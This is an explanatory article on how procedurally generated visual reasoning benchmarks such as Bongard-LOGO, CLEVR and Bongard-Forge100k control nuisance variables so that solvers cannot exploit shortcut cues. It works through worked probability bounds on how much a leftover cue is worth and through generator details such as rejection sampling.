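# Procedurally generated visual reasoning benchmarks: how controlled generation limits shortcut solutions

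## What a visual reasoning benchmark measures, and what a shortcut is

A visual reasoning benchmark is a set of problems, each made of one or more images and a known answer, used to test whether a computer system can work out a rule from pictures or apply one to them. Many computer vision benchmarks consist of photographs that people collected and labelled, but in a procedurally generated benchmark, a program draws or renders the images. The program's author decides what each image contains and which of its properties vary at random, and so can try to make sure that only the intended rule predicts the answer. A high score is good evidence that a system has grasped the rule only if no easier method gives the same answers.

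### Bongard's problems

Much of this work is modeled on one hundred puzzles that Mikhail Bongard, a Soviet computer scientist, published in a 1967 book on pattern recognition. Each puzzle shows six black-and-white drawings on the left that obey a rule and six on the right that break it. The solver has to find the rule and put it into words. Sometimes the right side has its own rule, as in problem 25, where the black figure is a triangle on the left and a circle on the right. Many of the puzzles are easy for people, such as problem 2, which has large figures on the left and small ones on the right. Problem 71 takes longer because its rule is that each drawing contains a figure inside a second figure, which is inside a third.

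Bongard wanted to show that the pattern recognition methods of his time fell short. Half a century later, Depeweg, Rothkopf and Jäkel (2018) tested a standard method in *Solving Bongard Problems with a Visual Language and Pragmatic Reasoning*. They measured ordinary features of the figures, such as position, area and perimeter, and fitted a decision tree (a classifier that sorts examples by a series of thresholds) to the twelve images in a problem. On problem 2 the tree split the images by perimeter, which is close enough to the intended rule, size, since large figures have long outlines. On problem 71, where the intended rule is about nesting, the tree also separated the left images from the right, but it used small differences in perimeter that happened to exist among those twelve drawings.

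Bongard chose the drawings to prevent such narrow readings, varying the shapes and the number of figures in problem 71. Depeweg and colleagues therefore treat the examples as a message from the designer rather than a random sample. In problem 21, a small figure is present on the left and absent on the right. Without the one drawing in which every figure is small, a solver might well conclude that large figures are also required.

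One hundred such puzzles can challenge a person or a hand-built program, but they are far too few to train a neural network. Nie, Yu and colleagues (2020) give this as a reason in *BONGARD-LOGO* for generating 12,000 new ones by program, and add that Bongard's method of carefully making one problem at a time does not scale. The solutions to the original problems have also been in print for decades. Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, cite a human average of about 47 solved out of the 99 problems from number 2 to number 100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, since overtaken by newer models, solved 44 unaided and 51 when it could also write small programs to check its candidate rules. The model may have memorized some of these solutions. To test for this, the researchers swapped the two sides of each problem, and accuracy barely changed (83.5%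 before, 83.8% after). This is a weak check, though, because the model was given the correct rule and only had to sort two held-out drawings. It leaves open whether the model could have recalled the rules themselves.

Generated problems avoid much of this worry, because the program can always produce new ones. *TACIT Benchmark* (2026), which describes a generated suite of puzzles in six reasoning domains, lists the usual advantages: unlimited scale, difficulty set through parameters, exactly reproducible output, and correct answers known from the start. But a flaw in the program, unlike a flaw in one of Bongard's drawings, recurs in every problem the program makes, and a network that trains on thousands of them has many chances to learn it.

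The task also tends to change. *RuleForge* (2026) observes that existing tests in Bongard's tradition mostly score a system either on sorting a new image or on stating the rule in words. Sorting is easy to mark automatically, but random guessing gets half the answers right. Stated rules need human judges. Langenfeld and colleagues had two people mark every answer and counted it only when both accepted it. They point out that a correct statement does not prove much about the sorting, since a model could say that it separates spirals from other shapes while using something else in the pictures.

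### Concept, nuisance variable, shortcut

A toy experiment is enough to define the terms. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small fully connected network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the top left or bottom right.

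The *concept* is the rule or property that the designer wants a problem to test, here shape. A *nuisance variable* is a property of the image that varies but should not affect the answer, such as position. A *shortcut* is a cue other than the concept that predicts the right answer better than chance. Position was a shortcut in these pictures, and the network used it. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance once the researchers broke the link between position and shape.

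Another shortcut was to count white pixels, because the moons were smaller than the stars. The training data fit all of these rules, so it did not single out the intended one. A test set with the same layout cannot reveal which rule the network learned. That requires pictures for which the rules give different answers, such as large moons and small stars.

Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" to mean a decision rule that works on test data of the same kind as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. For benchmark design, it is more useful to apply the word to the cue the rule relies on, whether or not any system has used it yet, because the designer has to find the cue before a system uses it. The cues a system learns also depend on the system. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position in the image, so it could not have learned the position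 rule in this experiment.

The best-known case of a shortcut is Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to answer arithmetic questions in the early 1900s. Careful observation revealed that he was reacting to cues from the people watching, so his correct answers were not evidence that he could do arithmetic. Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) recall his story in *CLEVR* and worry that systems that answer questions about images might succeed in the same way. They named their generated dataset (pronounced "clever") in homage to the horse. Geirhos and colleagues report another case, from a personal communication, in which rats seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences of colour, although rats see colour poorly. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell.

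### The definitions in terms of probability

Write Y for the label of an image (star or moon, obeys the rule or breaks it) and Z for a nuisance variable. Z is harmless when it is independent of Y, that is, when

p(y | z) = p(y)

for every label y and every value z. Someone who learns the value of Z then knows no more about the answer than before. The star and moon pictures violate this badly. If the two shapes are equally common, p(star) is 1/2, but p(star | top right) is 1.

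*Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) defines a nuisance as any random variable that affects the data and shares no information with the label, typically a shift or rotation of the image. A benchmark designer needs a looser definition, because position should not matter to the difference between a star and a moon even in a dataset where it predicts the answer. The designer has to make position independent of the label. The paper also proves that for any data x with a discrete label y, there is a random variable n, independent of y, such that x = f(y, n) for a deterministic function f. A generator can follow this structure by choosing the label, drawing the nuisance variables independently of it, and passing both to the renderer, the software that turns them into an image.

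Dependence between the nuisance and the label can inflate a model's score, and it can also make the model fail when that dependence changes. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) considers families of datasets that differ only in how the nuisance relates to the label. A predictor that fits one dataset in a family can do worse on another than guessing without looking at the image. For example, if the stars and moons exchanged corners, the position rule would get every picture wrong.

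How much a leftover cue is worth has an exact answer when the two classes are equally common. Let S be the cue, P its distribution among the positive images and Q its distribution among the negative ones. The total variation distance between them is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(s) − Q(s)|,

where the sum runs over all values s of the cue. It is 0 when the cue behaves identically in both classes and 1 when the classes never share a value. Someone who sees only the cue does best by naming the class in which the observed value is more common. That guess is right with probability ½ Σ max(P(s), Q(s)). The larger of two numbers equals half their sum plus half their difference, and P and Q each add up to 1, so the total comes to

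best accuracy from S alone = ½ + ½ TV(P, Q).

Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms and Hardness for Estimating Statistical Similarity*, prove the same fact in terms of error rate, showing that the smallest possible error rate is half of Σ min(P(s), Q(s)) and that this sum equals 1 − TV. *Mimic and Classify* (2018) calls the result folklore.

Suppose an accidental detail, such as a tiny gap in an outline, appears in 60% of the positive images and 50% of the negative ones. The detail is either present or absent, so TV = ½(0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10, and the best accuracy from this detail alone is 55%. With 100 positive and 100 negative images, a guesser who says "positive" when the gap is present and "negative" when it is absent gets 60 positives and 50 negatives right, or 110 out of 200, which is also 55%.

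Cues that are each only five points above chance can be combined to give higher accuracy. With ten such cues, independent of one another within each class, the best policy is to answer "positive" when six or more are present, which is right about 63% of the time.

Cues that are uninformative on their own can also determine the answer together. *Competency Problems* (2021), which deals with language data, starts from the principle that no single feature, such as one word, should carry information about the label by itself. That check is useful, but the star and moon pictures would pass it. If each shape appears equally often in its two corners, the left half of the picture holds as many stars as moons, and so does the top half. Horizontal and vertical position each have a TV of 0, but together they have a TV of 1 and give the answer every time. The condition p(y | z) = p(y) therefore has to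 hold for the nuisance variables jointly, and a designer who examines them one at a time can miss a perfect shortcut.

### Shortcuts in the image and shortcuts in the question

In a Bongard problem the solver sees only pictures, so a shortcut normally has to come from the pictures. Many other benchmarks ask a question in words about an image, and the words can reveal the answer. Johnson and colleagues give the example "What covers the ground?" People who write questions about photographs tend to ask this when there is snow, so a system that has learned this pattern can answer "snow" without using the photograph.

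*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang et al., 2025) defines a non-visual shortcut as any pattern that lets a model answer without the image, and identifies two sources of such patterns. One is general knowledge, since a language model can estimate the height of a refrigerator from what it has read. The other is the statistics of the benchmark. In VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding, more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench, some questions ask which of two objects is closer. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 such questions that mention them, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that mention one.

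To tell the sources apart, they trained a text-only model on part of each test's questions and answers and scored it on the rest. It gained 17.9 points over its untrained score on VSI-Bench and 13.1 on CV-Bench. It gained nothing on MMMU, a collection of expert-level questions from many disciplines, although GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice items without the image, presumably from knowledge. VSI-Bench and CV-Bench both build their questions from templates, so writing questions automatically evidently doesn't prevent shortcuts unless someone also balances the answers.

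The problem is common in benchmarks that researchers still use. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, gave five models the questions from 18 benchmarks without the images. The models averaged 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU. Lucky guesses among the answer options account for part of this, but the researchers still removed 40.7% of the pool when they cut every item that the models answered correctly more than 80% of the time for yes-or-no questions, or more than 50% for the others.

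Testing a model without the images cannot expose shortcuts that lie in the images themselves. CV-Bench also has shortcuts of this kind. In ordinary photographs, the farther of two objects tends to appear higher in the frame, so a model can often judge depth from the 2D layout. *CueClash* (2026) tested frontier models on the depth questions where a 2D cue points to the wrong answer. Those questions make up 15% of the total but account for 60 to 82% of the models' depth errors. Unusual layouts may also be harder for other reasons, but reliance on the cue would produce this pattern. Photographs seldom contain such misleading cues, so a photographic benchmark has few items that can reveal the effect. A program that renders its own scenes can place the farther object lower in the frame half the time.

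## Writing the concept as a program

To control which clues an image contains, the designer first has to write the concept in a form that a computer can execute. Bongard-LOGO uses a list of drawing commands from Logo, a teaching language of the 1960s in which a "turtle" moves around the page and leaves a line behind it. The turtle has a position and a heading, and it moves relative to them. In Python's turtle graphics, `forward(25)` moves the turtle 25 units in the direction it faces, and a separate command turns it on the spot. Repeating "go forward, turn right 90 degrees" four times draws a square.

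These commands don't specify a position on the page. The same four rounds draw a square in any corner and at any tilt, depending on where the turtle starts and which way it faces, and a longer unit of length makes the square larger. A list of corner coordinates would have to change whenever the square moved, turned or grew. The action program (the ordered list of commands that produces a shape) leaves out position, orientation and size, so it suits a benchmark in which they should not affect the answer. The software library that Nie and colleagues published with Bongard-LOGO leaves a shape's starting point and direction unset until it draws the image, then picks them at random.

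### Lines, arcs and turns

Bongard-LOGO has only two kinds of command, line and arc. Each takes a moving type, which sets how the stroke looks, and a length and an angle, both numbers between 0 and 1. The normal type draws a plain stroke, the zigzag type draws a jagged one, and the triangle, circle and square types build the stroke out of a row of small figures.

The angle needs some decoding. In the library's sample output, a 90-degree right turn appears as 0.250 and no turn at all appears as 0.500. So

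turn = (value − 0.5) × 360°,

where a positive result is a left turn. A value of 0 is a half turn to the right and a value of 1 is a half turn to the left.

Nie and colleagues give an example program of six commands. Suppose the turtle starts at (0, 0), facing right, and makes each turn before drawing the stroke. The heading below is measured anticlockwise from facing right.

| Command | Turn | New heading | Turtle ends at |
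|---|---|---|---|
| line(normal, 1.000, 0.500) | none | 0° | (1.0, 0) |
| line(circle, 0.583, 0.664) | 59° left | 59° | (1.3, 0.5) |
| line(square, 0.583, 0.672) | 62° left | 121° | (1.0, 1.0) |
| line(triangle, 1.000, 0.664) | 59° left | 180° | (0, 1.0) |
| line(zigzag, 0.583, 0.836) | 121° left | 301° | (0.3, 0.5) |
| line(square, 0.583, 0.328) | 62° right | 239° | (0, 0) |

The turtle draws a thick arrow with a point on the right and a matching notch on the left, ending where it started. The slanted sides are 0.583 long because each goes 0.3 across and 0.5 up or down.

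The stored programs draw the intended shapes only if the turtle turns before each stroke. The library's documentation puts the turn after the stroke, but in that order the same six commands leave the turtle more than one unit from where it began, so the outline doesn't close.

For an arc, the "length" is how far the stroke goes around a circle, on a scale where 0.625 means 90 degrees. The library also stores the circle's radius, which the paper's three-argument notation omits. The paper's other printed program contains two arcs. If their radius is 0.5, the same as the length of the straight sides, the program draws two pie slices, a quarter and a sixth of a circle, that touch at their tips.

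### Three kinds of problem

Bongard-LOGO's 12,000 problems fall into three types, and the concept has a different relation to the action program in each.

In the 3,600 free-form problems, the concept is the program itself. The generator joins two to nine random strokes into a shape, and each image contains one or two shapes. Most of the shapes have no name, though one with six strokes looks a little like an ice cream cone. All the positive images in a problem share the same sequence of strokes. The generator picks lengths and angles from a few well-separated values, because shapes that differ by only a degree or two would count as different concepts but look identical. Some negative images differ from the positive ones in a single command.

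The 4,000 basic problems use 627 shapes designed by people, such as fan, trapezoid, hourglass and turtle. Each problem's concept is one of these shapes or a pair of them. No concept appears twice, so at least 3,373 of the problems must use pairs. A dictionary lists the lengths and turns of each shape's strokes but not their moving types, which the generator picks at random for each stroke. One trapezoid may therefore have a zigzag side and a side made of little circles, while another has four plain sides.

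The 4,400 abstract problems use the same 627 shapes, but each concept is an attribute that many of the shapes share, or a combination of two attributes. Some of the 25 attributes are familiar, such as convex and symmetric. The less familiar ones include "have two parts", which means that the shape consists of two parts joined at a single point, and "balanced two", which means that the two parts have similar areas. The generator makes 20 problems for each concept, so there are 220 concepts.

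The library stores each shape's attributes, such as whether it is convex, in a table. The generator looks them up instead of computing them from the drawing commands, so a mistake in a shape's entry affects every problem that uses the shape for that attribute.

The attribute also describes the shape's ideal outline, which can differ from what is on the page. A square with zigzag sides is convex according to the table, although its edge has many small notches. Depeweg and colleagues, whose solver works on Bongard's original problems, measure convexity from the pixels, as the ratio of a figure's area to the area of its convex hull (the smallest convex region that contains it). A plain square scores 1 and a zigzag square scores less, so a solver that relied on this measure would have to learn how far below 1 a shape can score and still count as convex.

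### The same variable in different roles

Stroke type is part of the concept in the free-form problems, but in the other two types it varies without affecting the concept. Replacing a straight side with a zigzag one means a free-form shape no longer fits its concept, while a trapezoid is still a trapezoid after the same change. A network would therefore do badly on the basic problems if it had learned from the free-form problems alone that zigzags matter, and badly on the free-form problems if it had learned to ignore them.

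A solver can tell whether stroke types matter by comparing the positive images. In a free-form problem, all six have the same stroke types in the same order. In a basic problem, the types vary from image to image, which is good evidence that they do not matter. A particular stroke in a basic problem could have the same type in all six positives by chance, but if the five types are equally likely, the probability is only (1/5)⁵, or 1 in 3,125.

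Nie and colleagues call this analogy-making, which they consider more than ignoring noise. A person who sees a trapezoid made of little circles treats a row of circles as a straight side but can still see the circles. Nie and colleagues want a system to distinguish cases where such a detail is crucial from cases where something else should take priority. The name may be too strong, because a system could meet this demand by checking whether stroke type varies among the positives, without making an analogy in any richer sense.

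In Bongard-LOGO, position, size and orientation are always nuisances, but in Bongard's own puzzles they can define the concept. In problem 8, the shape is in the right half of the picture in one group and in the left half in the other. According to the On-Line Encyclopedia of Bongard Problems entry *BP8 Positioned right vs. positioned left*, this is the first of Bongard's problems in which absolute position matters. Bongard-LOGO's random placement would put about half of these shapes on the wrong side, and the problem would have no solution.

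Problem 8 also shows that a designer can keep a variable from giving away the answer by holding it constant instead of randomising it. All of the problem's drawings are small outlines, so neither size nor filling can separate the two groups. Holding a variable constant is simpler, but then the problem no longer tests whether a solver can ignore it. A shape near the middle of the picture would be ambiguous, so a generator for this problem would also have to leave a strip down the centre empty.

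Whoever writes a problem has to choose its nuisance variables, and the drawing software does not supply them. One example in the Bongard-LOGO library contrasts shapes in a horizontal row with shapes in a vertical one, so the author has to set the positions by hand instead of placing the shapes at random.

Keeping the same list of irrelevant properties across a whole benchmark limits what it can test. Depeweg and colleagues gave their solver functions for position, size and orientation because any of these could be the answer to one of Bongard's puzzles. A network that trains on thousands of Bongard-LOGO problems can learn to ignore them in every problem. Its score is then some evidence of whether it can decide if stroke type matters, but not of whether it can do the same for position.

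A designer can also easily leave something off the list. Nie and colleagues rule out size, orientation, position and the distance between two shapes, but they do not mention mirror images. Moving, turning and enlarging a lopsided shape never produces its reflection, which needs a different program with left and right turns swapped. So the generator never includes the reflection among the positives of a free-form problem, although a person might reasonably call the two shapes the same.

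### One shape, many programs

Each action program draws one shape, but many programs can draw the same shape. The turtle could start the notched arrow at any of its six corners, which gives six programs, and it could also draw the plain side as two shorter lines with no turn between them.

Nie and colleagues base the free-form problems on the idea that the program behind a shape uniquely characterises the concept. This works when the designer goes from program to picture, but it can fail in the other direction because two different programs may draw the same shape. For example, two plain strokes of equal length with a 60-degree left turn between them form a V. With a right turn, they form the same V in a different orientation, and orientation is a nuisance variable. A generator that made a wrong example by changing only that turn, and compared programs but not pictures, would put the same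 shape on both sides of the problem.

Different programs for a shape can also correspond to different ways of seeing it. For example, a turtle can draw an hourglass made of two triangles that meet at their tips in four strokes: along the bottom, up one long diagonal, back along the top and down the other diagonal. It can also draw one triangle and then the other, which takes six strokes. The four-stroke program corresponds to seeing each diagonal as one line, and the six-stroke program to seeing it as two lines that meet at the crossing.

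Nie and colleagues show a crossed shape that appears in one Bongard-LOGO problem with the attribute "have four straight lines" and in another with "have six straight lines". The solver cannot tell from that shape alone which count applies and has to look at the other images. They call this context-dependent perception. Similarly, an equilateral triangle may be an example of "equilateral triangle" in one problem and of "convex" in another.

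Linhares (2000) observes in *A glimpse at the metaphysics of Bongard problems* that a line stays whole where another line crosses it in Bongard's problem 85, but is split by the crossing in problem 87. Similarly, a triangle counts as one object in problem 6 and as three separate segments in problem 91. Linhares argues that a solver therefore cannot describe the pictures and find the rule in separate steps. If one module described each picture on its own and passed the description to a second module that searched for the rule, the first module would have to describe the same picture the same way every time, while these problems need different descriptions of the same arrangement.

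The program RF4, the only published attempt on Bongard's problems when Linhares was writing, avoided the difficulty by having its users supply the descriptions. It found formulas for 41 of the problems, but its users entered triangles and circles as symbols with coordinates, so they had already decided, for example, that a shape was a triangle and not three segments.

The argument rules out a module that commits to one description. It has less force against a module that offers several for the search to choose from, a possibility Linhares goes on to consider. A solver that recovers a drawing program from each picture faces the same choice, since several programs can usually draw the same picture. *Using Program Synthesis and Inductive Logic Programming to solve Bongard Problems* (2021) describes such a solver, in which a program-writing system called DreamCoder produces one turtle program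 for each of the twelve pictures. Another component turns each program into logical statements about the turtle's commands and the states it passes through, and a rule learner searches these statements for the difference between the two groups. The paper acknowledges that some facts, such as whether two shapes touch, are hard to extract from a program, and suggests examining the finished drawing for those. Crossings are also hard to extract, since no command in the four-stroke program for the hourglass corresponds to the point where the diagonals meet.

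### Rules that come with a checker

Bongard-Forge100k, the benchmark that *RuleForge* introduced in October 2026, writes the concept as a different kind of program. Its pictures show several objects, and its rules are mostly about how the objects relate, including how many there are, which contains which, and whether they line up or touch. Each of the 62 base rules has a description in words, a formal specification, a sampler that proposes scenes, and a checker function that returns 1 if a scene obeys the rule and 0 if it does not. For the rule "more outlined objects than filled ones", the checker returns 1 for a scene with two outlined objects and one filled object, and 0 if those counts are swapped.

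The generator keeps a scene as a positive example only if the checker returns 1, and as a negative example only if it returns 0. This is safer than relying on a table of attributes because the program tests every scene. It also lets the rule determine which variables are nuisance variables. For example, position can vary freely when the rule is about counting but is constrained when the rule is about alignment.

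The generator also discards a problem if certain other statistics, such as the number of objects or how often a colour appears, separate the six positives perfectly from the six negatives. This removes the worst accidental shortcuts, but a problem can still pass if a statistic sorts eleven of the twelve scenes correctly, or if the designers did not include the statistic that separates them.

There are 108,797 problems, about nine times as many as in Bongard-LOGO. Of these, 86,000 are for training. In the test set, 19,297 problems use rules that also occur in training, and 3,500 use 24 two-rule combinations that do not.

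Checkers make a new kind of test possible, in which the model writes the program. Given a rule in words and instructions for the drawing software, the model must write code that produces six scenes that obey the rule and six that break it. *RuleForge* runs each program five times with different random seeds and reports the share of the 60 scenes that the checker finds correct. Programs that fail to run score zero. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, with full documentation and no special training, scored 85.4% on the familiar rules and 83.4% on the new combinations. Training for the task raised the score of a much smaller model, UniLIP-3B, from 2.9% to 71.0% on the familiar rules. The trained model scored 38.4% on the new combinations.

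The model sees no example pictures in this test, so a high score shows that it can turn a stated rule into code, not that it can discover one. To connect the two abilities, the researchers had a trained model look at a problem, state the rule and then write a program from its own statement. The score on familiar rules fell from 79.4% with the correct rule to 38.7% with the model's own, and the score on new combinations fell from 50.1% to 21.2%.

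Those lower scores are weaker than they look, because a program that ignores the rule still gets about half its scenes right. Its "positive" and "negative" scenes are equally likely to satisfy the rule. When programs were based on the model's own statements of familiar rules, about 70% ran, and around 56% of the scenes from those were correct, compared with 89% for programs based on the correct rule. For the new combinations, about 50% of scenes were correct, which is chance level.

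The models had similar trouble putting a rule into words. On the new combinations, GPT-6 Sol picked the right rule from a list of options 84.1% of the time, but explained it correctly without the list only 5.3% of the time. A small language model graded the explanations and agreed with human judgement on 94% of a sample of 400. Some of the gap may come from problems that more than one rule fits. The checker ensures that all twelve scenes are on the right side of the intended rule, but not that this is the only rule that separates them. A model that found another such rule would get no credit for its explanation, whereas the list of options would point it to the intended one.

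The options needed human correction too. Another language model proposed many of the incorrect options. The researchers inspected 1,000 random test problems by hand and corrected 34 that had an ambiguous or invalid option. If the sample was typical and automatic checks did not catch the rest, about 740 of the 21,797 uninspected test problems have the same fault.

Langenfeld and colleagues have the solver do the checking. Their language model writes small programs to check its candidate rules, and a search fits the programs' adjustable parameters to the pictures. These programs have to recognise the concept in an existing drawing, while a Bongard-Forge100k program only has to produce new scenes that contain it. Recognition is harder to automate because a program that receives only the picture has to find the objects first, whereas the Bongard-Forge100k checker can read the number of outlined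 objects from the scene's description.

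## Randomising position, orientation and size, and rejecting overlapping strokes

Bongard-LOGO's generator randomly chooses the position, orientation and size that an action program leaves unspecified, and it discards free-form shapes whose strokes overlap too much to read. Random choice keeps these properties from revealing the answer, but discarding shapes can reintroduce such cues.

### From program to picture

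To make a free-form shape, the generator that Nie and colleagues wrote goes through these steps:

1. It chooses the number of strokes, from two to nine.
2. It picks each command at random, independently of the others: line or arc, moving type, length and angle.
3. It runs the program in the renderer and checks whether the strokes overlap heavily.
4. If they do, it goes back to step 2 and picks new commands, until a shape passes or the number of attempts reaches a limit.

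For shapes designed by people, the generator looks up the strokes and chooses only their moving types at random. It then gives every shape of either kind a random starting point, initial heading and unit length.

Picking candidates at random and discarding those that fail a test is called rejection sampling. After a failed attempt, the generator returns to step 2 rather than step 1, so the number of strokes stays the same. If it chose a new number after each failure, nine-stroke shapes would become rarer than two-stroke ones, because strokes in longer programs have more chances to overlap.

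The limit on attempts weakens this protection slightly. If 30% of long programs pass the test and the generator makes at most ten attempts, it would fail every time for 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of long shapes, and would apparently keep a tangled drawing. If 80% of short programs pass, this would happen to about one short shape in ten million.

The overlap test also changes which programs survive. For example, five equal lines with a 90-degree left turn before each one draw a square and then retrace its first side, so the generator should reject that program. Rejecting it doesn't reveal which examples are right if the generator applies the same test to right and wrong examples, but it may not. The generator makes some wrong examples by changing one command in the program for the right ones. In a square with a tail, the fifth stroke continues straight on from the fourth. Changing "no turn" to "90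 degrees left" before the fifth stroke puts the tail on top of the first side, and if the generator doesn't test for this, the overlap could show that the example is wrong.

It is unclear from the published descriptions whether a changed program has to pass the overlap test. If it does not, a solver can use heavy overlap as a shortcut. Suppose that there were equal numbers of right and wrong examples, and that one in five changed programs overlapped heavily while no right example did. A solver that answered "wrong" whenever strokes overlapped heavily, and "right" otherwise, would be correct on every right example and a fifth of the wrong ones, or 60% overall.

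Neither the paper nor the library's documentation gives the ranges for the starting point and the unit length, the maximum number of attempts, or how much overlap counts as heavy. The documentation from Nie and colleagues says that the drawing code gives each shape a random size, position and orientation "with minimal chance" of collisions, assuming an image has no more than two shapes. It does not explain how the code avoids collisions. Judging these choices requires reading the source code or measuring the images.

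### Variables that constrain one another

Where a shape is and how it is turned do not affect whether its own strokes overlap, so rejecting overlaps cannot bias position or orientation. Size could matter if stroke thickness is fixed, because the strokes of a small shape would then run together.

Large shapes are more likely to collide because they leave each other less room, and even a single large shape can be placed in fewer positions. Bongard-LOGO images are 512 pixels wide. If the whole shape has to fit, the centre of a shape 100 pixels wide can be anywhere in a band of 412 pixels, while the centre of a shape 400 pixels wide is limited to a band of 112 pixels. Large shapes therefore tend to be near the middle, which is harmless as long as it holds equally for right and wrong examples.

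The same link between size and position can make answers hard to mark. Langenfeld and colleagues had to mark a proposed answer to Bongard's problem 2 (large figures against small ones) which said that the shapes on one side of the problem extend to or near the edges of the frame, while those on the other have plenty of white space around them. Only one of the two raters accepted this, so it counted as wrong. Both rules sort the twelve drawings the same way, because a large enough figure is always close to the frame, but they would sort a small figure in a corner differently.

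Even when the unit length is random, the total length of line in a drawing can help separate right examples from wrong ones. The total equals the unit length times the sum of the lengths in the program, and that sum differs between programs. Suppose the right examples add up to 4 units and the wrong ones to 4.5, because one stroke is longer, and the unit length is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 2 centimetres. The right examples then have 4 to 8 centimetres of line, and the wrong ones 4.5 to 9. Answering "wrong" only when the total exceeds 8 centimetres classifies all the right examples and 22% of the wrong ones correctly, which gives 61% accuracy if the two kinds are equally common.

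A wider range of sizes helps. If the unit length runs from 1 to 4 centimetres, the same method gets 57%. No finite range can bring this down to exactly 50%, and very large shapes run off the page while very small ones become illegible. The designer could instead change another stroke to keep the total the same, but then the wrong example would differ from the right one in two places.

### Lengths and angles that are far enough apart

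Position, heading and size can take any value in a range, but the lengths and angles in a free-form program come from a few well-separated values, so that right and wrong examples differ visibly.

If one unit of length is 100 pixels, strokes of length 0.50 and 0.52 differ by two pixels, and turning a 100-pixel stroke one degree further moves its end by less than two pixels. The random unit length makes the comparison harder, because a viewer cannot tell whether a stroke is long or the whole shape is large. The viewer would have to rely on proportions within a shape, and notice that one stroke is 52% rather than 50% as long as its neighbour in drawings of different sizes and tilts. Failing at this would show that a solver measures imprecisely, rather than that it cannot find the concept.

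Using fewer values would still leave plenty of variety. For example, two stroke types (line or arc), five moving types, four lengths and eight angles would give 2 × 5 × 4 × 8 = 320 possible commands. That allows about 100,000 programs with two strokes and more than 10²² with nine, while the benchmark needs only 3,600 free-form concepts.

The *TACIT Benchmark* takes the same approach in its pattern puzzles, which show a three-by-three grid of tiles with one missing. The shapes come in three sizes and four rotations, each a quarter turn apart. In one version of the test, the system draws the missing tile, and a program accepts the drawing only if it scores at least 0.997 against the correct tile on a standard measure of image similarity, where 1 means identical. Such a strict comparison works because there are only a few legal tiles and they look clearly different.

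### Placing objects in a rendered scene

CLEVR's images show simple objects on a flat surface, with perspective and shadows, so its generator has more to randomise and can fail in more ways. Johnson and colleagues start from a random scene graph, a list of the objects with their attributes and spatial relations, and render it with the 3D graphics program Blender. Each scene has three to ten objects, each a cube, sphere or cylinder of random size, colour, material and position.

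*CLEVR Image Generation*, the guide to the rendering code, describes the procedure in more detail than Nie and colleagues do for Bongard-LOGO. The program loads a basic scene with a ground plane, a camera and several lights, and moves the camera and lights by small random amounts. It then adds objects one at a time, trying random positions for each until its centre is far enough from the centres of the objects already placed. If it runs out of attempts, it deletes every object and restarts the placement.

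Objects must also be a minimum distance apart from left to right and from front to back. CLEVR counts one object as behind another if it is even slightly further from the camera along the ground, so without this margin some questions would depend on differences too small to see. The well-separated lengths in Bongard-LOGO serve the same purpose. According to the guide, the program measures the margin along the ground, but the paper describes margins between the objects' centres in the image. These differ because the same gap on the ground looks smaller when it is further from the camera.

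Objects in CLEVR can partly hide one another, but each must have at least 100 visible pixels in a 320 by 240 image, about 0.13% of the picture. To check this, the program gives every object its own flat colour, renders the scene without lighting or shading, and counts the pixels of each colour. This quick render saves time because a finished image took about four seconds on a fast graphics card of the time. One card would have needed more than four and a half days to render all 100,000 images.

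These rules can introduce correlations between variables that the generator chose independently. A large object can hide a small one completely, while a small one rarely hides a large one. The visibility rule therefore removes some scenes in which a small object stands behind a large one, which makes objects behind large ones slightly more likely to be large. The restart rule could have a similar effect if objects do not keep their sizes when the program restarts, which the guide does not specify. Crowded scenes would then contain a smaller proportion of large objects than sparse ones, because large objects are harder to fit in.

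Both effects may be small, and CLEVR's generator later balances the answers to its questions. But balancing answers across a whole group of questions does not ensure balance within each kind of scene the group covers.

CLEVR restarts when placement fails, so it never keeps a scene that breaks the placement rules, but restarting may skew the choices the program makes again. Bongard-LOGO instead limits the number of attempts and keeps the number of strokes fixed, which may let some tangled shapes through.

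A third option is to allow overlap and account for it in the marking. In one *TACIT Benchmark* task, the solver has to colour the nodes of a network so that no two connected nodes match. Nodes may cover one another in the picture, and the program that checks the colours takes this into account when it samples them. No pictures need to be rejected for overlap, so no such cue arises, but some pictures are harder to read.

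### Keeping appearance separate from the rule

The *SPHINX* software (Alam, Chae and colleagues, 2025) separates concept variables from nuisance variables by putting them in different modules. It generates 25 types of visual puzzle from three kinds of module. Motifs are small pictures, such as crescents, polygons or pinwheels, with settings for properties such as size, angle and number. Tilings are layouts, such as square or hexagonal grids. Tasks are rules, such as "which of these has a different symmetry?" Since a task can use many motifs, a designer can vary a puzzle's look without changing its rule.

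One type of puzzle shows four frieze patterns, which repeat along a strip, and asks which one has a different kind of symmetry. People got 48.4% of these right, compared with 25% for guessing. In one example, a strip looks unlike the other three but shares its symmetry with two of them, while the correct answer looks ordinary. Alam and colleagues report that people often relied on such superficial cues. Lack of practice probably also lowered scores, since the participants had no training and those who were more familiar with such puzzles scored much higher. A misleading strip like the one in the example is only possible because appearance varies separately from the rule. If strips with a different symmetry always looked different, people could score well without considering symmetry.

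The separation is incomplete because some rules only make sense for some motifs. If the task is to identify the rotation that turned one tile into another, a tile that looks the same after a quarter turn has several correct answers. The task can therefore specify asymmetric motifs. SPHINX also pairs each puzzle with a checker that confirms it has exactly one correct answer.

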